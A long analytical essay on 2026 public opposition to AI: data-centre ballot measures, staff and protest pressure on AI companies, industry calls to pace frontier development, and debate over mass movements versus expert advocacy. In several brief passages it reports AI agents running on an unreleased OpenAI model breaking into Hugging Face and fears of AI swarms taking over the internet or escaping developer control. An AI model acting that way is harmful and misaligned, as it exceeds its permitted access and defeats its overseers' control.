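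Harwood is a weak exception. The town of about 940 people voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large developments of any kind. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said it would have been a financial burden on a small city and that the vote was not simply about data centres.

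Harwood also shows why timing matters. Its mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025, and one resident says people learned of the project about three weeks before construction began (Rogelberg, 2026, *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*). Applied Digital says it goes well beyond the legal requirements for public meetings. People in Monterey Park also found out late, but before the council had voted on the project.

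### Why people object

Electricity bills come up most often. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people mentioned utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. In Monterey Park, the developer offered to pay for its own substation and promised that residents would bear none of its costs, but this did not satisfy opponents.

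Others resent the tax breaks. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while their schools closed.

Other common complaints are noise, diesel fumes, the loss of land and secrecy. Black environmental groups add that companies tend to put polluting buildings in communities of colour. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control alongside electricity costs and land use.

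Dislike of AI or the companies behind it is harder to find. A mathematician told Monterey Park's council that the city should be "for people, not machines", which might be a view about AI or just about living beside a large industrial building. The measures in Bonatesta's breakdown concern things such as land, electricity, water and cost, and none of them depends on whether the computers train an AI model or stream films.

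The votes are therefore poor evidence that people fear losing control of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres grew during 2026 while expectations of AI hardly changed. Distrust of AI companies may still make people less willing to put up with noise from a data centre. Researchers could test this by describing the same building to two groups, telling one that it will hold hospital records and the other that it will train chatbots.

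### The dispute over water

How much water a data centre uses depends mainly on how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling carries heat away as water vapour, so the operator has to keep replacing the water. A closed loop reuses the same liquid, so it needs little new water, but it usually uses more electricity.

In Monterey Park, opponents of a data centre seem to have been wrong about its water use. Food & Water Watch's *In Massive Victory, Community Stops Monterey Park Data Center* (2026) describes the defeated project as "water intensive". But the city's 2024 study estimated that the project would add only 3,962 gallons a day to water demand, or about 0.05 percent of the city's total.

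That estimate was for the smaller first design and measured the increase over the existing offices' water use, so the data centre's total use would have been higher. It also left out water used by the power stations that would supply the electricity. But even an increase ten times as large would have been about half a percent of the city's demand.

The residents had a better case on electricity, since the data centre would have used three times as much as the entire city, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*. Water may matter much more elsewhere. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 500,000 gallons a day, about 126 times the increase expected in Monterey Park. A data centre that used that much water could be a serious burden in a dry region, so residents should ask for the expected water use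 before they protest about it.

### Whether refusals slow AI development

Refusing a data centre slows AI only if the company cannot soon build elsewhere. Four cities near Monterey Park, including Vernon and the City of Industry, want to attract data centres and other industry with quick permits and tax incentives. Vernon and the City of Industry have about 300 permanent residents each, so few people there can object. The data centre industry's trade group says bans send jobs and tax revenue to neighbouring areas. It has an interest in saying so, but the campaigners evidently also expect projects to move nearby, because they are now fighting projects in the City of Industry.

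The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) tells developers that choosing a site now depends on political and community risks as well as access to power. This suggests that companies are learning to avoid hostile towns, which would move construction more than reduce it. Moving still takes time, especially if the best sites for power are in towns that refuse data centres. Statewide moratoriums would make moving harder, though a company can still build in another state.

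Some refusals may not affect AI developers. According to Monterey Park's study, the building would have held servers for private clients, who might just move them from elsewhere. At 49.9 megawatts, it would also have been small for a frontier AI data centre. The one under construction in Port Washington for OpenAI and Oracle is to draw 1.3 gigawatts, 26 times as much, and the referendum there did not stop it.

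### A distraction, or the only lever that works

Opposition to data centres could distract from what AI developers do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a new data centre, and a council that refuses a rezoning cannot make OpenAI test its next model. Residents often confront a property investor such as HMC StratCap instead of an AI company. Politicians can also satisfy angry voters by attacking data centres while leaving AI developers alone, as the House arguably did in September when it acted on energy costs but not on AI.

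Supporters can reply that local opposition is one of the few ways ordinary people have managed to influence the AI industry. Public pressure also helped to defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Residents of Monterey Park got a binding ban within six months of hearing about the project, while people who want Congress to regulate frontier AI are still waiting. The residents' campaign probably took little effort away from that cause, since few of them would otherwise have lobbied for safety tests.

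The distraction argument is more convincing when applied to politicians' time than to residents'. It is strongest against people who present the November votes as a demand for a pause, because few of those voters were asked about anything like that.

The 833 groups could eventually become useful to people who want AI regulated, much as local Tea Party groups became useful to Republicans. They have mailing lists, they know their councillors, and some have beaten a large company. But their members joined to protect a neighbourhood, and many may stop campaigning once it is safe. The activists who won in Monterey Park went on to oppose the next data centre rather than the companies that train AI.

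## What pressure does to AI companies

People who object to an AI company training its next model have to persuade the company or someone it depends on, such as its staff, customers, investors or regulators, because no council votes on whether the training may go ahead.

### Who can move a company

Staff have the most direct influence on an AI company, because a researcher who leaves can join a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic, which he runs, because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

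Amodei has a motive for believing this, since it helps justify building a technology he considers dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that some candidates name the practice only to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, though they might still copy it.

Amodei thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Investors have been harder to reach. Climate activists buy shares in energy companies to press them from within, but outsiders cannot easily buy shares in a privately owned start-up. That is changing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, when *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticised its politics.

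Fear of regulation affects every AI company at once, so none has to worry that a rival will gain by ignoring it. Protesters can create that fear only by influencing lawmakers, and the marches lawmakers have seen so far have been small.

A march past an AI company's office can embarrass the company, and its staff may see it. But the researchers with the most influence rarely join in, and are more likely to sign a letter, argue with their managers or resign. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once explained the small turnouts at protests by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer.

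Safety researchers at the leading AI companies have had some success arguing from within. They have persuaded the companies to set aside significant computing power for work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Critics call such work "safetywashing" if it mainly makes a company look careful while it races ahead. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US compares AI companies to Exxon, which knew about the effects of fossil fuels and lied about them. He thinks campaigners should not trust the industry or let it frame the debate.

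### How companies usually respond

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, which helped to explain why data centres make good targets, is also the broadest collection of cases, covering 43 disputes. Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results. They added cases from the news and two earlier studies, then removed duplicates, leaving 87 candidates. To qualify, a case needed identifiable people who took concrete action and made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. They stopped adding cases when further ones taught them nothing new.

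Organisations mostly fought back, and they did so in six ways.

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about fares, was "a separate legal entity".
- They denied or played down the harm. After one of its driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, Cruise at first left out of its report that the car had dragged the person along the road.
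- They tried to stop people from challenging them at all, for example by claiming that a law did not apply to them.
- They defended the system as better than the alternative, or blamed the people operating it.
- They kept the details secret. Idaho called the formula that set disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.
- They made small concessions and delayed the rest.

Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes into four levels: a person may get compensation or a corrected decision, the organisation may repair or abandon the system, the organisation may change its wider policies, or a government may change the law. Pressure may also have little effect.

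By the study's coding, organisations abandoned the disputed system or project in 16 of the 43 cases, and only six cases ended with a symbolic response or none. That success rate is probably much too high for protests in general, because a complaint that a company ignores seldom makes the news. The two earlier studies also dealt partly with institutions' decisions to give up on algorithms, which would tilt the sample further towards success. However, the sample also misses some successes, because a company may change its plans without telling anyone.

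Many of the targets were also governments, police forces and employers. Unlike a school district that stops using an algorithm to evaluate teachers, an AI company cannot go back to what it did before AI. Cases that involve large changes to a company's own plans are therefore more useful here.

| Case | Who applied the pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 Google employees | Google let a military contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons |
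| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers | Both companies kept the contract |
| Hollywood strike, 2023 | The writers' union | Studios agreed to limits on their use of AI |
| Books used for training, 2023–25 | Authors who sued Anthropic | Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy its datasets of pirated copies |
| Character.AI, 2024–25 | Bereaved families, regulators and the press | The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s |
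| Pause letter, 2023 | Thousands of signatories | No pause |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, 2025 | One activist | No reported reply |

The people who won something could stop work, sue or embarrass a company over a particular harm, and they asked for something the company could survive. Studios still make films, and the judge in the book writers' lawsuit ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought. The people behind the pause letter and the hunger strike asked companies to stop developing their main product. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices, but Pi and colleagues found no report that the company talked to him.

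### Google's promises

The best-known victory for an AI company's staff was Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. News reports revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

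Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The original victory had not ended the military project either, because other contractors carried on with it. Staff had changed what Google did for several years, which is more than any march has achieved, but they had no way to hold the company to its promise once its managers wanted military customers again.

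In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government for $1.2 billion under Project Nimbus, on terms that prevent them from halting the service because of a boycott. Workers protested with letters and demonstrations, and the companies answered that the service was not for military work. A customer who saw Maven collapse under protest has good reason to want such a clause, so a successful protest can make it harder for later ones to succeed.

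In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to hold to similar limits. Google employees alone had provided four times as many signatures in 2018. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so the staff were asking their employers to give up business that a rival had just lost.

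In 2025 PauseAI made a more modest demand, that Google keep its safety commitments. Google and other AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to assess the dangers of their frontier models and to be open about how they did it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and did not publish a full safety report until weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer, and the open letter signed by more than 60 politicians followed in August. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

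That campaign had several advantages over the hunger strike. Google had made the promise itself, anyone could compare two dates to see whether it had published on time, and it could easily have complied by holding the model back until the report was ready. Lawmakers also took up the complaint after a few dozen people protested, and lawmakers can put more pressure on a company than protesters can. But the Seoul promise was voluntary, so the lawmakers could only ask Google to explain itself.

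### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people who run AI companies began to ask for something closer to what the protesters want.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
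| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law and announces delays at Anthropic |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers the events from April to July. The letter of 28 July had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, for instance by finding ways to check that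 every company was keeping to it.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their main fear was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

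Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

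In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators inside every frontier company, and would let the government block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

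### Why the companies spoke up

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, and neither is public opinion. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to be useful for studying the dangers of powerful AI.

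Executives rarely admit to giving in to pressure, so his own account cannot settle the matter, but the order of events supports it. Americans had soured on AI by March 2026, while the calls to slow down came that summer and autumn, when the technology was changing much faster than opinion. Anthropic asked for a way to pause in June, before the Hugging Face disclosure and three months before Coxon resigned. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei that same month, argued that politics was far too slow for a technology that in four years had come to write most of the code at major AI companies.

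Public pressure explains the timing of the later statements better than their content. Amodei's September essay appeared within days of Coxon's post, and his November essay came less than four weeks after an election in which voters had turned against data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, had already promised to make AI regulation a priority. A chief executive who expects a law has good reason to publish his own draft before Congress writes one. But a plan that committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators probably took more than a few days to prepare.

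Staff pressure is difficult to separate from the companies' own judgement. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the July letter themselves, so it did not put much pressure on them. Other signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety at Google DeepMind. In a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter may have made it harder for less willing executives to stay silent, but it seems mostly to record what senior people in the industry had come to believe from working with the models.

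The government had also given the companies a more practical reason to want rules. After forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two models, the Trump administration made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules for either decision. Companies may well prefer a clear law to case-by-case decisions by officials. This explains why they would ask for standards, but not why they would ask to slow down.

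On this evidence, the best explanation for the companies' calls for a slowdown is what they saw their models do. Public alarm probably made those calls earlier and louder. Street protest seems to have played a small part. PauseAI had demanded a slowdown for three years, and the executives took up the idea only when their own models frightened them. Protesters may have helped make the idea familiar, but Amodei traces it to the 2023 open letter, not to any march.

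### The charge of regulatory capture

In September, David Sacks called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

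The charge is plausible on its face, because a rule that slows every company down benefits whichever one is ahead. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked for such a rule. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Two details of Amodei's plan suggest that it isn't self-serving. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. A company writing a law for its own benefit would ask for the opposite on both points, as much of the industry has done on state laws. If pacing mainly protected the leader, Altman and Musk should also have objected, since they were behind. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and rivals may find the details less attractive. Terry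 (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that his proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. A day later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for strict limits. These reports are compatible, because a company can want limits in general and dislike a competitor's version of them.

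A good rule may also help the company that proposed it. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it concerns power rather than motive. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he does not think the industry should police itself. Pull the Plug, which demands binding citizens' assemblies, would presumably agree with him.

### What the companies have changed

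Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has delayed its newest model by six weeks because the filters meant to catch misuse were not good enough. The company may extend the delay if it is still unsatisfied in January. It also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company.

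The evaluators matter most to outsiders because they can report whether the company keeps its other promises. Nobody had that role when PauseAI accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, so campaigners had to rely on what Google chose to publish.

Some of the other changes are smaller than the headlines suggest. Any careful company would delay an unfinished product to fix a faulty filter, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, not in development. *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) says the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model until January 2027. If so, that is closer to what protesters want, though the delay is only a few weeks. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier model to help develop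 the next one, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone.

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. The company had never intended to sell the model, so it lost no customers, although the decision did set back its research.

Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety before, and a six-week delay to a major product is a real sacrifice. But he has made clear that Anthropic will not stop advancing while competitors overtake it.

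## Whether public pressure leads to the right rules

Lawmakers under strong public pressure to act on AI could still pass bad rules. This risk is the serious part of the third complaint against the protests, which is that they take effort and credibility from better approaches. The protests divert little effort, because PauseAI has spent very little compared with what donors have given to experts and institutions. If the movement does harm, it is more likely to do so by undermining other people's work.

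### The case against a movement

Leicht supports rules on AI safety, but he argued in September 2025 that a popular movement for them would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who fear extinction.

He starts from the view that a movement holds together because people commit to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and that they judge it by its progress on those demands. If its leaders change the demands, some members feel betrayed and the movement may split. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different grievances because it had one fixed demand. After the referendum, its supporters did not move on together to another cause.

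Leicht thinks AI safety has no policy demand that will stay useful for long. The best rule depends on how close Chinese models are to American ones, and on how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training, later training, or the computing it uses while answering, all of which keep changing. When the facts change, a crowd that has marched for a proposal cannot drop it as easily as a small group of experts can.

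Campaigners also cannot measure whether a law has made extinction from AI less likely. Road safety campaigners, by comparison, can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the count stops falling. Some apparent victories may even make things worse. If strict rules on releasing a model lead a company to keep it for internal use, the public sees one fewer dangerous product, but the company can still use the model to build a stronger one. Unreleased models can also cause harm themselves, as when agents running on a model OpenAI had never released broke into Hugging Face.

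If supporters want only "something done about AI", a politician can satisfy them with a law that does little for safety. And if safety advocates don't give supporters a clear story about what to demand, causes with better stories will take over the movement. Leicht expects anger about jobs, technology companies, inequality or the environment to turn it into an "everything bagel of populist commitments". He adds that lawmakers discount support they think is manufactured, and that the public may blame moderate experts for what radical protesters do.

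He would prefer several narrow groups, each representing people with a specific interest. His model is Encode, which has used its standing as a youth organisation to press for laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work. Such groups are harder to take over, but none of his examples has an obvious reason to make loss of control over AI its main concern.

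### A pause at the level of GPT-4

A movement's demands can go out of date. Leicht thinks a movement built in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, or around a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for training a model, would be "basically unworkable today".

He is right that nobody could impose such a pause now. Companies have released many stronger models, including some that anyone can download, and no government could recover all the copies. But the demand became unworkable because governments did not grant it. If they had agreed to a pause in 2023 and it had held, those models would not exist. A demand can become unworkable if nobody meets it in time, and that is as much a reason to act quickly as a reason not to make the demand.

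The limit on calculations is a better example, because it would have gone out of date even if everyone had obeyed it. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they halved the amount needed every year, a limit set in 2023 would by 2026 allow a model as capable as one that needed eight times the limit in 2023. Companies could also keep the first training run below the limit and add abilities afterwards. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limit and revising what it counted.

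Adjusting the technical limits is a job for an agency, and the treaty PauseAI wants would create one. Its supporters could keep demanding a pause while specialists changed the limits. PauseAI has already changed which models it wants to pause, from those more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023 to "the next generation of AI" in 2026, without an obvious revolt. But that change was easy because the group was still demanding a stop at the frontier. It would be much harder for a group called PauseAI to tell its members that a pause was the wrong policy.

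### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI agrees that a pause is only a means of preventing catastrophe. It says it would support a better way if one emerged, but that people can't rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

PauseAI would leave the details of policy to others. It borrows a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need people in four roles. *Citizens* treat concern about the problem as normal, *rebels* force it onto the agenda through defiance, *reformers* work inside institutions and draft policy, and *change agents* organise the public. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent, and groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as reformers. If the facts change, the reformers can rewrite a proposal without consulting every protester.

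This answers much of Leicht's point about changing policy, if the two sides cooperate. But Leicht advises policy groups to keep their distance. A policy strategist in Washington has also complained that PauseAI US is hard to work with because its head personally attacks him and others for their contact with people from AI companies. One of her staff replied that she is right to confront people who join those companies. PauseAI's international body is separate from PauseAI US, but outsiders may not know that.

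PauseAI's other safeguard is its local chapters, which must accept its mission and can lose the right to use its name. It wants members to recruit people they know and train them to organise others, citing the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising. The research gives PauseAI good reason to expect committed members from local groups, but it doesn't show that those members will stay committed to the same policy.

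So far, PauseAI has only partly kept its message focused on extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI, although the chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. At the London march in February 2026, a sympathetic marcher noticed that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction.

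PauseAI later wrote that people who had come to that march because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. The same marcher, who was at the assembly, disagreed, saying that people sat at tables and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

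### Who might take the movement over

Some critics fear that experienced politicians and companies will redirect public anger once activists have stirred it up. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways. On one reading of its history, the railways ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies might similarly set up their own safety body, persuade governments to write it into a treaty, and carry on with "safety research" that nobody else is allowed to do.

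PauseAI takes this seriously. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a member from another chapter, who had worked on climate change, warned within minutes that companies could use them as cover. That is a good sign, but stopping a company's lawyers from influencing a treaty is much harder than spotting a weakness in a volunteer's draft.

Public anger about AI is already useful to people with other aims. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington (NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026)). The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) reports that both men attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind AI. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), then asked whether Democrats would embrace "the new AI-fueled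 economic populism". Someone can sincerely want to curb the power of billionaires and also fear extinction, but a tax on billionaires would not stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

Politicians can also take up the popular complaints and ignore the others. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that by March 2026 Donald Trump had made gestures towards child safety and protecting communities from higher electricity prices, while still aiming for American dominance in AI.

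Organisers who want to mobilise large numbers of people have a reason to encourage the same drift. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The result supports the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who hope campaigns about everyday concerns will also build support for measures against the severe risks.

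A worker who has lost her job to AI agents and someone who fears extinction need different rules. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht points out that the worker wants the agents out of offices. A ban on their use would satisfy her even if companies kept building stronger models in private. For someone who fears extinction, those private models are the main danger. Both might march for a "pause" and not discover their disagreement until somebody drafted the law.

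Supporters of a broad coalition reply that staying out would be worse. Alex McCoy, who works on the left for Humans First, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. He blames job losses, surveillance and extinction risk alike on investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. He is probably right that a movement will form anyway. Joining it would give safety advocates a say, but they may still fail to persuade its other members.

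### The risk of partisan division

A movement could also make AI a partisan issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened to climate change in the United States and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". If voters came to see a pause as a Democratic policy, many Republicans would oppose it for that reason alone. A treaty needs votes from both parties to get through the Senate.

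The Washington event suggests that this has not happened yet. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, described AI as disrupting the usual alliances. Battiston and colleagues' experiment is also mildly reassuring, because political statements about AI reduced support for the petitions at both extremes. But the statements came from an invented politician, and people may react very differently to Trump or Sanders. Democrats are already more worried than Republicans, so organisers who recruit wherever it is easiest will end up with a mostly Democratic movement.

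### What private advocacy has won and lost

Instead of building a movement, people can persuade officials, lawmakers and companies directly, and this has achieved more than the marches have. Transformer credits direct persuasion with President Biden's 2023 executive order, the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical experts from leading companies to test models and inspired similar bodies elsewhere.

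By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation, according to Alfour (2026), writing for the group in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. That is an impressive rate for cold emails, but backbenchers risk little by signing, and Britain still has no such law.

Not all of these gains have lasted. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, though the British institute has survived a change of government. If a large constituency supported such policies, politicians would at least lose votes by reversing them, which is part of PauseAI's case for building one.

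Private persuasion can also backfire. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned influential readers that AI could cause human extinction, and it helped lead some of them to found OpenAI. Discussing the AI safety community's closeness to AI companies, METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

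Leicht still prefers the private route for rules that need precision. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once the public cares strongly about an issue, politicians attach it to whatever they already campaign on, and the issue's fate then depends on the economy and the news. His example is an AI proposal from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he calls so incoherent that even likely supporters defend it only as a way to "send a message". He thinks public attention works much better for blocking a policy than for designing one, and the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws fits this view.

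But officials working in private can also write rules that fit the risks badly. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the American system for reviewing new models gives too much weight to hacking, because the administration happened to be frightened by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Early access to a model helps companies repair their software before criminals can attack it. Early access would help much less against a model that could design a new disease, because nobody can stockpile vaccines for every possible pathogen in a few weeks.

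Another objection, which Leicht says "keeps me up", is that his proposal is undemocratic, because experts and politicians would settle important questions before most voters have noticed them. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem first, and that voters can judge the results at the next presidential election. This answer is less convincing because some bad decisions about AI may not be reversible by then.

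His plan also depends partly on the movement he opposes. He tells AI companies to accept moderate rules now because angry voters may otherwise impose harsher ones later. Companies will believe this warning only if voters seem capable of imposing those rules.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Some past movements did lead to regulation. In the mid-1980s, few Europeans had heard of genetic modification (GM), in which scientists alter a plant's genes directly. European governments hardly regulated it before 1990, but by the end of the decade, supporting GM was politically damaging.

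The change began with events that had little to do with the safety of GM food. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. GM crops arrived in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Newspapers covered GM food more often and more harshly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

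Activists made good use of this with small protests. Some took over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes, and others went naked to the World Food Summit. Campaigners also pressed supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. Some activists destroyed experimental crops, which made field trials expensive. Trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

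Several governments, some with Green parties in office, banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to allow new approvals, and the EU then approved no GM crops for several years and tightened its labelling laws. Companies came to accept strict common rules because differing national bans were worse for them. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

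People disagree about whether Europe's rules on GM foods were the right ones. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Defenders of the rules answer that people had other reasons to want them, including effects on wildlife and the power of seed companies. The rules that public pressure produced have also been hard to update, including the parts that many scientists thought mistaken. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they covered newer, more precise gene-edited crops, and European negotiators did not agree to exempt many of these until December 2025.

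### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze drew far larger crowds and made a demand much closer to PauseAI's. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. In polls, large majorities of Americans favoured a freeze. In November 1982, voters approved it in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

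The freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting it in May 1983, but voted the same month to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. President Reagan had argued that it would lock in Soviet advantages, and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest marchers. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

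The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless credits the movement and protests in Europe with pushing Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, as support for the freeze grew, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and talks on long-range weapons opened that June. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy, rather than just freeze, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

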